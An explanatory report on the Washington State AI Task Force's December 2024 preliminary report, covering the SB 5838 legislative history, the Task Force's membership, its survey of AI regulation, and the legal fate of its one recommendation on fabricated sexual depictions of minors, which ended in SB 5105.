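# The Washington State AI Task Force's Preliminary Report of December 2024

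## What is the report and who produced it?

The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024) is a 49-page survey of artificial intelligence (AI) and its regulation. It is the first of three reports that a 2024 state law, Senate Bill 5838 (SB 5838), required from the new Task Force, and is referred to in the law as the preliminary report. The Attorney General's Office administers and staffs the Task Force. An interim report followed on December 1, 2025, and a final report on July 1, 2026. The Task Force makes one recommendation for new law in the inaugural report, asking the Legislature to extend criminal liability to fabricated sexual images of minors whether or not the minor is identifiable.

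The Washington State Attorney General's Office dates the report's release to December 30, 2024, one day before the legal deadline. Summit Law Group's *Inaugural Report Update* gives December 31, the day the office emailed the report to the firm. Attorney General Bob Ferguson, who had requested the law and signed the report's opening letter, was by then governor-elect. *Washington State AI Task Force raises AI transparency, accountability as priorities*, an article from January 2, 2025, refers to him by that title. SB 5838 requires the reports to go to the Governor and the Legislature, so Ferguson was about to take over one of the offices that receive them.

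### How SB 5838 came about

Ferguson proposed the task force before the 2024 legislative session with Senator Joe Nguyen, a Democrat, and Representative Travis Couture, a Republican. The Washington State Attorney General's Office announced that the group would have 42 members and would deliver a first report by December 1, 2025, and its final findings by June 1, 2027. Couture's companion bill in the House, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1934* (2023), lists the 42 seats, including two for federally recognized Tribes, four for technology companies or their trade groups, at least five for communities especially vulnerable to algorithmic bias, and one each for teachers, students and sheriffs. The bill mainly addressed generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Later versions covered AI in general.

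The group's size drew criticism from the start. At the first Senate hearing, on January 10, 2024, Bob Battles of the Association of Washington Business called 42 members cumbersome, though he granted that an earlier plan had about 72. GeekWire's *Can a 42-member AI task force get anything done* reports that a state working group on blockchain, of similar size, never formally met because it could not get a majority of its members together. Two days before the hearing, five trade associations had written to legislators asking for fewer members, a larger share of them from industry, and a neutral administrator such as Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the state's IT agency. They also wanted interim recommendations due in December 2026 and a final report in late 2027, because they thought the proposed schedule "inadequate for a comprehensive review and recommendations".

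The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024) reduced the task force to nine members and made its first report due eleven months earlier, by December 31, 2024. The original bill had set that date as the deadline for the group's first meeting. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024) raised the membership to 13 and restored some of the time for the second and third reports, but kept the first report's deadline.

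| Version of the bill | Seats | First report | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, December 2023 | 42 | December 1, 2025 | none | June 1, 2027 |
| First substitute, January 2024 | 9 | December 31, 2024 | July 1, 2025 | November 1, 2025 |
| Second substitute, February 2024 | 13 | December 31, 2024 | December 1, 2025 | July 1, 2026 |
| As enacted, March 2024 | 19 | December 31, 2024 | December 1, 2025 | July 1, 2026 |

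The number of seats grew from 13 to 19 after further lobbying. At a House committee hearing on February 20, retail and hospitality witnesses asked for a guaranteed business presence, and both industries got a seat. The staff summary of that hearing, in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024), also records worry about the short timeline. Opponents regarded the Attorney General's Office as a partisan body and its oversight of the group as "the fox guarding the henhouse". Fourteen people testified that day, and six, including Nguyen, later sat on the Task Force.

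According to the bill history on the Washington State Legislature's *SB 5838* page, the Senate first passed the bill on February 8 by 31 votes to 18. The House passed an amended version on February 29, 68 to 28, and the Senate accepted the amendments on March 4, 30 to 19. Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on March 18, and an emergency clause put it into effect the same day.

### The nineteen seats

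SB 5838 calls the 19 members an "executive committee", with subcommittees to advise it. (The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024) describes a nine-member committee, probably a leftover from the January version, but then lists 19 seats.) The President of the Senate and the Speaker of the House each chose two legislators, one from each of the two largest caucuses in their chamber. The Attorney General chose the other 15, and the law limited him to people with experience in technology policy. The members in December 2024 were as follows.

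| Seat | Member |
|---|---|
| Senate caucuses | Joe Nguyen (Democrat), Matt Boehnke (Republican) |
| House caucuses | Clyde Shavers (Democrat), Travis Couture (Republican) |
| Governor's Office | Sheri Sawyer |
| Attorney General's Office | Yuki Ishizuka |
| WaTech | Katy Ruckle, State Chief Privacy Officer |
| State Auditor | Scott Frank |
| Universities or research institutions | Magdalena Balazinska, University of Washington |
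| Technology industry groups | Kelly Fukai, Washington Technology Industry Association |
| Business associations | Ryan Harkins, Microsoft |
| Community advocates (three seats) | Tee Sannon, ACLU-Washington; Vicky Tamaru, buildJUSTLY; Paula Sardinas, WA Build Back Black Alliance |
| LGBTQ+ community | Leah Koshiyama, Salesforce |
| Retail | Crystal Leatherman, Washington Retail Association |
| Hospitality | vacant |
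| Statewide labor organizations | Cherika Carter, Washington State Labor Council |
| Public safety | Darrell Lowe, Redmond police chief |

Two members worked for technology companies, although the law reserves no seat for one. Koshiyama, who leads responsible-AI work at Salesforce, held the LGBTQ+ seat. The Attorney General's Office lists Harkins under "Software Industry", but SB 5838 has no such category, so by elimination he held the seat for business associations. Montana Miranda of the Washington Hospitality Association had held the hospitality seat but left before the preliminary report came out, which brought the task force to 18 members.

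Tribes had no seat on the Task Force. The original bill gave them two, but the January rewrite removed both, and the enacted law mentions Tribal representatives only as possible members of subcommittees. The Attorney General's Office acknowledges the omission in the preliminary report and offers a partial remedy, a Tribal Advisory Group under its Tribal liaison, Asa Washines. It also set up a Business Advisory Group, which the Association of Washington Business and the National Federation of Independent Business lead. Both groups can inform the Task Force but have no vote.

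### From the first meeting to the deadline

Ferguson announced the appointments on June 21, three months after the law took effect. The list from the Washington State Attorney General's Office names 18 people, every member except the office's own representative. The office scheduled the first meeting online for July 26, from nine to noon, within the 45 days that SB 5838 allowed. *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), a page from the state's public affairs broadcaster, TVW, lists training in the state's open-meetings and public-records laws on the agenda.

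During public comment, Changlin Li, of a Seattle group called AI Safety Awareness, objected that a two-year process was too slow for a technology that changes in weeks and months. He told the members that Washington had a chance to lead, but "we must seize it now, not two years from now". The Center Square's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting* includes his remarks. Members or future members of the Task Force had also heard the opposite objection, that the schedule was too short for careful work.

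The Task Force spent much of the next three months getting organized. SB 5838 names eight subjects for subcommittees, from education to cybersecurity. On July 26 the members added three more subcommittees: Ethical and Responsible AI/AI Governance, Transportation, and Climate and Energy. (The Center Square counted a fourth, on whether the state should have a permanent technology committee, but the preliminary report doesn't mention it.) The Attorney General's Office lists nine public subcommittee meetings in a first round between August 13 and September 4. It lists none in 2024 under the name of the health care or state security subcommittee. Several participants pointed out that eleven subcommittees with such broad subjects would interfere with each other's work. On October 29 the Task Force agreed and merged six of them into three, which brought the total back to eight. Industry and Innovation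 joined Climate and Energy, Labor and Employment joined Transportation, and Government Efficiency joined State Security and Cybersecurity.

At the same meeting, the members adopted bylaws and elected a leadership committee of Nguyen, Couture, Ruckle, Carter, Fukai and Leatherman to set priorities. The Task Force had no formal rules for adopting a recommendation until then, nine weeks before the deadline.

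Under those rules, a subcommittee drafts a recommendation in its area and sends it to the full Task Force. The members vote by roll call, and a simple majority can send the recommendation to the Legislature and the Governor. The bylaws state a general preference for consensus, and when members don't reach it, staff must note dissenting opinions in the minutes and in the Task Force's reports. The bylaws don't specify whether a majority means a majority of all members or of those present. Ten members make a quorum, so if it means those present, six votes could approve a recommendation. Members may send a proxy if they give written notice at least two hours ahead.

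The subject of the 2024 recommendation had come up before these rules existed. On October 11, two subcommittees, Ethical and Responsible AI and Consumer Protection and Privacy, met jointly. TVW's agenda for that meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), lists two substantive topics, guiding principles for AI and possible legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Only the second was ready for a vote that year. The office's list shows only one subcommittee meeting after October 29, on November 20. Summit Law Group received the text of the recommendation on December 11, and the Task Force approved it at its third meeting on December 16.

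The Task Force had 158 days between its first meeting and the deadline, and it held three full meetings in that time, one of them only for the vote. SB 5838 requires findings or recommendations on 17 subjects but does not assign any of them to a particular report, so the Task Force could leave most of them for later. The trade associations had asked for almost two more years and predicted that the time allowed would be too short for a comprehensive review. They were right, at least for the first report, although the Task Force could have done more by the same deadline if it had started in March with its rules already written.

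### What the 49 pages contain

The main text takes up 17 pages, and a good part of it is about the Task Force itself. Four pages of background on AI's uses, risks and regulation follow Ferguson's letter, the list of members and a one-page summary. Two pages repeat the 17 subjects from the law, two recount the year's meetings, and one covers public participation and the advisory groups. The recommendation and the case for it take up one page. The main text ends with two pages on plans for 2025.

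Twenty-seven pages of appendices follow, and then five of endnotes:

- the full text of SB 5838 (four pages)
- the bylaws (six pages)
- the record of the December 16 vote (one page)
- a survey of AI policy in other jurisdictions (fourteen pages)
- guidance on elections (two pages)

The report's copy of the bylaws is missing page 4, which cuts a sentence in half and leaves out the start of the rules on the leadership committee. The background chapter refers readers to Appendix 1 for other states' laws, which are in Appendix 4. These errors suggest that the staff finished the report in a hurry.

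The bylaws put the Attorney General's Office in charge of developing all three task force reports, and the office thanks students and faculty of the University of Washington's Technology Law & Public Policy Clinic for research help. The agenda in TVW's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Voting Meeting* (2024) lists a roll call on the recommendation as the only item for decision on December 16, with no vote on the report as a whole. The 18 members are therefore more directly responsible for the one-page recommendation than for the background chapter or the fourteen-page survey, which are best read as the work of the Attorney General's staff and their student researchers.

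## What does the report find about AI's uses, risks and regulation?

The background chapter is a primer by the staff of the Washington State Attorney General's Office on what AI does, what can go wrong with it and how governments have begun to regulate it. The staff cover regulation in more detail in Appendix 4. Both parts draw on published material and contain no new data on how people, companies or agencies in Washington use AI. The appendix is more reliable than the chapter because it mostly cites the bills and laws themselves, while the chapter relies heavily on news stories and business columns.

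### Uses

The staff define AI broadly, as technology that learns from information to do tasks people associate with human intelligence. By that definition, grammar checkers and voice-to-text programs are AI, and the technology is decades old. The staff credit OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with speeding up AI's development. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million active users by January 2023.

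The chapter divides AI into two types, generative and predictive. The staff's examples of generative AI are office tasks such as summarizing meeting notes and managing contracts. Predictive AI learns from past data to forecast outcomes or behavior. Most of the chapter's other examples are predictive, though the staff don't classify them. Banks use AI to search transactions for signs of fraud, and businesses use it to forecast sales and decide how much stock to hold. In health care, algorithms trained on X-rays and MRI scans help doctors find tumors and fractures, and researchers use AI to predict how a new compound might affect the body. Cars use AI for lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, and self-driving cars use it to interpret data from cameras and radar. In homes, AI runs voice assistants and thermostats that learn when people need heat.

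The chapter's only measure of how common AI is in business comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which reported that half of businesses had adopted it in 2022 and 72% had by early 2024. Professional services firms accounted for most of the increase. The figures aren't specific to Washington, and they count any company that uses AI at all, so they don't show how much businesses depend on it.

The part on uses has 18 endnotes. Six cite Forbes and three cite academic journals. The rest include a New York Times guide to buying thermostats, a car-shopping site, a recruiting firm's blog and a post on Medium, where anyone can publish. Such sources can show that a product exists, but they are weak evidence that it works well. Some come from companies with a stake in the answer. The source on Google Maps, for example, is Google's own blog. WaTech had published a better local source in 2024, a report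 that discussed use cases for generative AI. The Washington Office of Financial Management drew on that report in its own study of the state workforce, but the background chapter doesn't cite it.

### Risks

The staff give most attention to AI systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whom to hire, how to rate an employee, which treatment a patient gets, and who qualifies for credit or public benefits. Many of these systems are "black boxes", whose reasoning outsiders can't see. Rejected applicants may therefore be unable to learn why they were turned down, and regulators may be unable to find and correct errors.

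Algorithmic bias makes this worse, and the chapter gives two examples. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that facial recognition made far more errors on women with darker skin, because its developers had trained it on too narrow a range of faces. In lending, banks once refused loans in certain neighborhoods, a practice known as redlining, and a model trained on their records may learn to repeat it. The staff treat both as one problem, but they have different causes and would need different remedies. Training on a wider range of faces should improve facial recognition, while more loan records from the same banks would only teach the lending model the same discrimination.

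The report supports these risks with weaker evidence than it could have. The staff cite a TEDx talk and a university's blog post for Buolamwini's research and give no error rates. Their source on AI in hiring is an Entrepreneur article, and their source on employee evaluation is a Bloomberg story about one company's new product. The chapter shows that such systems are on the market, but not how many decisions they influence or how often they get them wrong.

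Training data also raises concerns because it may contain personal information and creative work whose owners never agreed to its use. According to the staff, no law in force required developers to disclose what data they had used.

Generative AI can also produce deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio of events that never happened. People use them to commit fraud and to spread false information about candidates or voting procedures. The staff note that candidates have shared deepfakes too. The staff also discuss fabricated sexual images, including images of children, which are the subject of the Task Force's one recommendation.

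Appendix 5 is a two-page *Voter Guide to AI and Elections*. It warns that chatbots present errors as fact, and cites a February 2024 study in which they gave wrong registration deadlines and told people they could vote by text message, which no state allows. It advises voters to trace a post to its original source, check deadlines with the county elections office, and look for distorted features or uneven shadows in pictures. However, the report came out eight weeks after the November 2024 election. The guide also says that no requirements to disclose AI-generated content exist, which is too sweeping for Washington. As the staff explain in Appendix 4, a 2023 state law, SB 5152, lets candidates sue the sponsor of an election advertisement that uses synthetic media to misrepresent them, and a sponsor who clearly disclosed the manipulation has a defense.

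The staff write that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency together used about 2% of the world's electricity in 2022. That figure doesn't separate out AI, and nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release. They add that AI can help predict dangerous weather and reduce waste. The task force's *Interim Report* (2025) says that data centers use nearly 6% of the electricity Washington produces.

The risk pages don't mention AI in weapons or loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. Weapons are mainly a federal matter, which may explain their omission. That reason doesn't apply to loss of control, since California's legislature had just passed a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to build in a way to shut them down. The staff describe that bill in Appendix 4. The interim report mentions both dangers in its account of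 a bill in Congress. The risk pages also omit job losses, although SB 5838 calls for a review of workforce impacts. Job losses come up only in Appendix 4 and in the plans for 2025.

### The survey of other jurisdictions

Washington's main AI policy at the time was Executive Order 24-01, which Governor Inslee signed on January 30, 2024. It covers generative AI in state government and doesn't regulate private companies. The order required agencies to identify possible uses, write guidelines for buying and monitoring the technology, plan training for state workers, and work out how to assess its effects on vulnerable communities. Their final reports and guidelines were due in January 2025, just too late for the Task Force's first report.

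Eight students from the University of Washington's law clinic, supervised by Professor Jevan Hutson, helped with the rest of the survey. According to UW Law, they finished the first part of their work in fall 2024. Zach Kogut built a spreadsheet of state AI bills that had passed, stalled in committee or been vetoed. Carter Gale summarized federal, state and some local civil rights laws. Other students collected data on harm from AI, including faulty facial recognition, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person. The office had specifically asked for research on court decisions and pending lawsuits, but Appendix 4 has no section on either, or on existing civil rights law. Esha Kher and others tried to recommend how the United States could apply foreign approaches. The appendix describes the laws and policies of the European Union (EU) and six other countries but doesn't advise Washington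 to copy any of them. The students' work continued into 2025, so some of it may have come too late to include.

The survey is strongest on the states. State legislatures considered 693 AI bills in 2024, up from 191 in 2023, according to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. Most never became law, so the counts are a better measure of legislators' interest than of regulation. Still, 31 states passed at least one resolution or law on AI in 2024.

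Three bills show how differently states approached the problem:

- **Colorado's SB 205**, enacted in May 2024, covered any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. Developers, and the companies that use their systems, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using a system also had to assess its impact, tell consumers what part it played in a decision, and report any discrimination they found to the state attorney general within 90 days.
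- **California's AB 2013**, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, such as where it came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information.
- **California's SB 1047** would have applied to the most advanced models, including those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to assess safety, build in a way to shut the model down and report incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

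Colorado's law covers AI systems based on the decisions they affect, while California's SB 1047 would have covered models based on their size or ability. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it would miss small models used in high-risk settings but cover large ones doing harmless work. Washington would face the same choice between approaches in any general AI law. The Preliminary Report describes the veto and Newsom's reasons but doesn't take a side.

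The appendix also covers subjects on which Washington had already tried to pass laws. SB 6299, a 2024 bill, would have required employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate current employees, but not job applicants. It passed a Senate committee but never reached a floor vote. Illinois enacted a broader law the same year that covers hiring and bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. To attract the industry, New Jersey offered $500 million in tax credits, and New York put $250 million into a university research consortium.

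The report gets some details wrong. It lists California's SB 1001, a law against bots that pose as people to sell things or win votes, among the transparency laws of 2024, but the link in its footnote leads to the legislature's 2017–2018 session.

The report summarizes the EU's AI Act fairly, but its sourcing has a serious problem. The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. It bans those with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, in areas like health care and law enforcement, must be tested and documented. Providers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must tell people they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems have no obligations. The chapter's source for the four tiers is a European Parliament briefing from January 2019, more than two years before the European Commission proposed the Act.

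The chapter also makes the unsourced and incorrect claim that "All requirements of the Act will be effective in July 2026". The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and that its obligations have taken effect in stages. The first bans applied from February 2, 2025, five weeks after the report came out. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products a year later. The staff's date was only slightly early for the main deadline, but a Washington company that relied on it would have expected the first bans 17 months too late.

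### What has changed since

The federal part of the survey went out of date first. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, three weeks after the report's release. He had won the election well before the staff finished writing, but they don't warn that the order might not last. By the end of 2025, the task force was describing federal policy as largely deregulatory.

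Colorado's SB 205 never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, which drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes what remains as mainly rules on transparency, documentation and consumer rights for automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Readers of the survey had fair warning that SB 205 might change, because the staff quote Polis's complaint that it created "a complex compliance regime" and report that he wanted changes before it took effect.

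California, by contrast, enacted the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in 2025, which requires developers to publish transparency reports, adopt protocols against catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. The act revives part of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

The EU postponed the main part of its law in July 2026, when the staff had expected all of it to be in force. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade federation, the new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems embedded in products. The same amendment banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans are due to take effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

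The Task Force later commissioned three studies on subjects that the first report covers in little detail. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists them as *Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities*, *Overview of Existing State and Federal AI Regulation* and *Washington State AI and Labor Survey Report 2026*. The review of existing law, which SB 5838 had called for, and the worker survey came out with the final report in July 2026.

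The survey gave the Task Force some Washington data of its own. The Stand's *How does AI impact you?* (2026), an article on a labor news site, invited employed workers, unemployed workers and students about to enter the job market to take part. The questions covered how well they knew AI tools, what they thought of them, and how they expected AI to affect their work in the near future and the long term. Participation was voluntary and readers could answer online, so respondents may not be typical of the state's workers.

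## What did its one recommendation ask for, and what became of it?

The Task Force asked the Legislature to remove the word "identifiable" from HB 1999, a criminal law that had been in force for six months and covered fabricated depictions of minors only if the minor was identifiable. In March 2026 the Legislature extended the law to depictions in which the minor isn't identifiable, but only if they are obscene, a condition the Task Force hadn't mentioned. Without that condition, the change would probably have conflicted with the First Amendment.

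### What HB 1999 covered

Washington already criminalized dealing in sexually explicit depictions of minors, bringing them into the state for sale or distribution, possessing them, and viewing them online. HB 1999 extended those offenses to fabricated depictions of an identifiable minor, with the same penalties as for real ones. Tina Orwall, a Democrat from Des Moines, Washington, sponsored the bill while in the House and later moved to the Senate. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024) records votes of 95 to 0 in the House and 49 to 0 in the Senate. The law took effect on June 6, 2024, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1999*.

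A minor was identifiable if the image itself, or information displayed with it or connected to it, showed who the minor was. The prosecutor then had to establish the minor's identity in court. State law doesn't require that for authentic images, so the proof needed depended on whether the image was real, which police couldn't always tell. The law also didn't cover fabricated depictions of minors who don't exist, or those based on real children whom nobody could recognize.

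Orwall had deliberately drawn the line there. She told Crosscut, in *WA bill would add explicit deepfakes to child pornography laws* (2024), that the first step was to help identifiable people who were being harmed. She thought the law could expand to cover other images, but that this would take work at both the state and federal level. Russell Brown, executive director of the Washington Association of Prosecuting Attorneys, defended the bill against free-speech objections by saying it dealt with the faces of real people. Prosecutors had therefore relied on the word that the Task Force later wanted to delete.

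Even with that limit, Joanne Smieja, the only opponent to testify at the Senate hearing, doubted that HB 1999 was constitutional and called it disproportionate. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024), she objected that someone with a fabricated image, made without harming a child, would face the same punishment as someone with a recording of actual abuse.

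### The Task Force's case for removing the word

The Task Force mainly argues that fabricated images take up investigators' time and make real victims harder to find, and that the word "identifiable" makes the law harder to enforce. It also cites testimony on HB 1999 about "procedural challenges" when officers find an image and don't know whether it is authentic.

To show the scale of the problem, the report cites figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of suspected CSAM from the public and internet companies. In 2023, the center's tip line received more than 35.9 million reports containing more than 100 million files, an increase of over 20% in three years. That year, police also sent the center 4,673 requests for help identifying victims, containing more than 32 million images and videos.

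These numbers show how much material investigators face, but they are weak support for this change because they cover all suspected CSAM, and the Task Force doesn't estimate how much of it was fabricated. It also doesn't cite a Washington case that failed because of the word "identifiable". Under a broader law, police would still need to find out which images show a real child who may be in danger, but prosecutors could bring a case before anyone had finished that work, or when nobody could. The testimony about procedure therefore supports the recommendation better than the millions of reports do.

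The members approved the recommendation by roll call on December 16, 2024. Sheri Sawyer of the Governor's Office, Scott Frank of the State Auditor's Office and Vicky Tamaru of buildJUSTLY missed the meeting but sent their support, so at most 15 of the 18 members voted. No dissent appears alongside the recommendation or the voting record, although the bylaws require staff to report any.

### Why deleting the word was not enough

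The recommendation doesn't mention the First Amendment, although the US Supreme Court had already limited laws of this kind. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a 1996 federal ban on sexually explicit computer-generated images of minors who don't exist, finding it overbroad. It reasoned that governments may outlaw child pornography because making it harms a real child, and that this reason doesn't apply when no real child is involved. It also held that the government can't ban lawful speech merely because it might encourage some viewers to commit crimes.

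HB 1999 was less vulnerable under that ruling because it covered images of identifiable minors, who are real people whom a fabricated image can harm. Without the word "identifiable", the law would also have covered images that depict no real person, including those with serious artistic or scientific value. A defendant could have argued that it repeated the 1996 ban, and a court might well have agreed.

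The Task Force had some evidence for a reply. It cites a 2023 investigation in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known CSAM images in an open dataset that developers use to train image generators. If a generator has learned from records of real abuse, it is harder to argue that its output has no connection to real children. However, the Task Force mentions the finding only as background to the burden on police, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove such a link for any one image.

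An obscenity requirement is a safer answer. Neither the federal nor the state constitution protects obscene material, as legislative staff explain in the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5105* (2025), so the state can ban it whether or not it shows a real person. Washington's definition follows the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Miller v. California* (1973), and it has three parts:

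- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the material as a whole appeals to a prurient interest.
- The average person, by the same standards, would find that it explicitly shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
- Taken as a whole and in context, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The material has to meet all three, so prosecutors must prove more than they would if the image showed the abuse of a real child.

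### From SB 5094 to SB 5105

Two Senate bills on the subject followed within a week of the Task Force's vote. Senator Manka Dhingra, a Democrat, prefiled the first, the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5094* (2025), on December 20. It is the closest match to the recommendation because it removes the identifiability requirement from the definition of a fabricated depiction and has no obscenity test. It also goes further than the recommendation by raising the time limit for prosecuting these offenses from three years to ten and widening the separate crime of sexual exploitation of a minor to cover filming a minor who is unconscious or unaware.

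SB 5094 had a drafting problem as well as a constitutional one. The word "identifiable" was in the chapter's definitions, but the prosecutor's duty to establish the victim's identity was in a separate section on defenses, which the bill did not change. The bill would have made fabricated depictions of nonexistent minors illegal while still requiring the state to establish who the minor was. Simply deleting the word, as the Task Force had proposed, would have had the same result.

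Orwall's SB 5105 followed on December 23, according to FastDemocracy's *Concerning offenses involving fabricated depictions of minors*. The Senate Law & Justice Committee heard both bills on January 16, 2025. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5094* (2025) records that opponents called SB 5094 unconstitutional under *Ashcroft* because it lacked an obscenity standard. Witnesses on SB 5105 were already arguing about obscenity, so that bill seems to have included the concept from the start without defining the term. On January 23 the committee added the definition to SB 5105, adopted the longer time limit and the wider exploitation offense from SB 5094, and sent the bill to the full Senate.

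The January version created a new gap by replacing "identifiable" with "obscene" instead of keeping both. Critics at the hearing had warned that this would legalize fabricated images of specific, known children if the images weren't legally obscene. The final text, the Washington State Legislature's *Second Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5105* (2025), closes the gap by applying to a fabricated depiction only if it shows an identifiable minor or is obscene.

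Technology companies got less of what they wanted. Rose Feliciano of TechNet, a trade group, asked senators to protect companies that search their sites for CSAM and developers who test whether their AI systems will produce it. In January, the committee added immunity from prosecution for people who find such material while doing this work and report it immediately. The final law omits this immunity and provides only that these offenses don't affect a service provider's liability under federal law.

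The Senate passed SB 5105 unanimously on February 5, 2025, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Senate passes bill banning AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025). A House committee approved an amended version on March 31, but the full House didn't vote on it that year. The bill had to go through the Senate again in 2026, and the House passed it 93 to 0 on March 3. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA bill to strengthen laws against child sex abuse* describes the vote as unanimous in both chambers. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on March 25. It took effect on June 11, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Washington Senate Bill 5105*, nearly 18 months after the Task Force's vote.

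### One image under three rules

Suppose police find a realistic sexual image of a minor on a suspect's computer, but software generated the whole image and no such child exists.

Under HB 1999, possessing the image is not a crime because there is no identifiable minor. If investigators had been unable to establish where the image came from, the prosecutor could have charged it as authentic, but the defense could have argued that the child wasn't real. Supporters of the 2025 bills told senators that disproving this was "becoming impossible".

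As worded, the recommendation would make the suspect liable for possessing the image whether or not it was obscene, provided the Legislature also removed the duty to establish the victim's identity. The defense would cite *Ashcroft* and would have a strong case if the image wasn't obscene.

Under SB 5105, the prosecutor has to prove that the image is obscene but not that the minor exists. The suspect can't use as a defense that he didn't know whether the image was artificial or whether the child was real. This deals with much of the practical problem the Task Force described, because uncertainty about an obscene image's origin should no longer defeat a case. If the image had instead shown a recognizable child from the suspect's town, the prosecutor could have proved the child's identity instead of obscenity, as under HB 1999.

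A drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph would not count as a fabricated depiction under any of the three rules, because each covers only images that depict a minor "in a realistic manner".

### The remaining First Amendment dispute

Defense lawyers still opposed the bill in 2026. Ramona Brandes and Sonja Hardenbrook, who spoke for the Washington Defender Association and the Washington Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, objected to letting the state prosecute without showing that a minor exists. They argued that this repeated the error in the 1996 federal act, since child pornography loses its constitutional protection because of the harm to a real child, not because of its content. Supporters replied that the 1996 act had no obscenity test, and that courts had upheld a later federal statute that had one. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2ESSB 5105*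 (2026) summarizes both arguments. Brown testified in favor again, along with Laura Harmon of the King County prosecutor's office and John Hillman of the Attorney General's Office.

The supporters have the better argument on the general point. The state doesn't need a real victim to ban obscene material, and the law requires proof of obscenity whenever the minor isn't identifiable. The Legislature slightly weakened its position by arguing in the law's opening findings that fabricated depictions may desensitize viewers and make future abuse more likely. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Ashcroft*, but the law can be defended without it.

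A ban on private possession is harder to defend. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government may not punish people merely for having obscene material in their own homes. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish private possession of child pornography, but it based that decision on the need to protect the children who appear in it. Neither ruling clearly covers an obscene image of a child who doesn't exist. In February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal district judge in Wisconsin followed *Stanley* and dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors, but let the other charges stand. The government appealed.

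A district court's ruling in Wisconsin doesn't bind judges in Washington, but a defendant there could raise the same argument. SB 5105 makes it a felony to possess obscene fabricated depictions or view them online, with no exception for the home. The risk is limited to cases in which someone privately keeps or views obscene images of minors who aren't identifiable. *Stanley* doesn't protect people who sell or distribute such images, and the rules for identifiable minors have a separate basis. If a court struck down one part of the law, its severability clause would keep the rest in force.

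At the January 2025 hearing on SB 5094, the opponents also objected to the punishment. They argued that people who only view or share such images are very unlikely to abuse a child themselves, and that first-time offenders should have a treatment option. They also wanted the law to treat dealing and possession differently when extending the time limit for prosecution. The Legislature didn't take up either idea in SB 5105. Possession remains a class B felony, with a maximum of ten years in prison, and the ten-year time limit applies to both possession and dealing.

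### How much credit the report can take

The preliminary report can't have prompted either bill, because senators had filed both before its release on December 30. The Task Force's earlier work might have, since two subcommittees had discussed the subject in October and Summit Law Group had the text of the recommendation nine days before Dhingra filed SB 5094. But only four days passed between the Task Force's vote and the finished bill, so Dhingra had probably started work before the vote.

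The bill's supporters mostly credited people outside the AI Task Force. Washington State House Democrats' *Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen Protections Against Sexual Exploitation Clears Both Chambers* (2026) credits prosecutors, investigators and the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, a separate law enforcement group. FOX 13 Seattle names the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office as the sponsors' partner. The Legislature's findings don't mention the AI Task Force, and Orwall talked about extending her law in February 2024, a month before the AI Task Force existed.

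In July 2026 the Washington State Attorney General's Office counted the measure among four Task Force recommendations that the Legislature had enacted "in whole or in part". The Legislature enacted this one in part, adopting its aim but not the simple deletion. The idea had the backing of a Task Force that included a police chief, a Microsoft executive and an ACLU policy director, and one member, Paula Sardinas, testified for both bills in January 2025. That support may have helped, but HB 1999 had passed with no votes against it, and a stronger version was likely to find votes anyway. The recommendation did not help with the harder task of writing a version that could survive a court challenge.

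## Did the report propose guiding principles, and how was it received?

The preliminary report contains neither guiding principles for AI nor a definition of ethical AI, though SB 5838 required the Task Force to recommend both. The Washington State Attorney General's Office names the principles in the report as the Task Force's first job for 2025. The report drew little public comment, and commentators disagreed about whether it had recommended anything on transparency.

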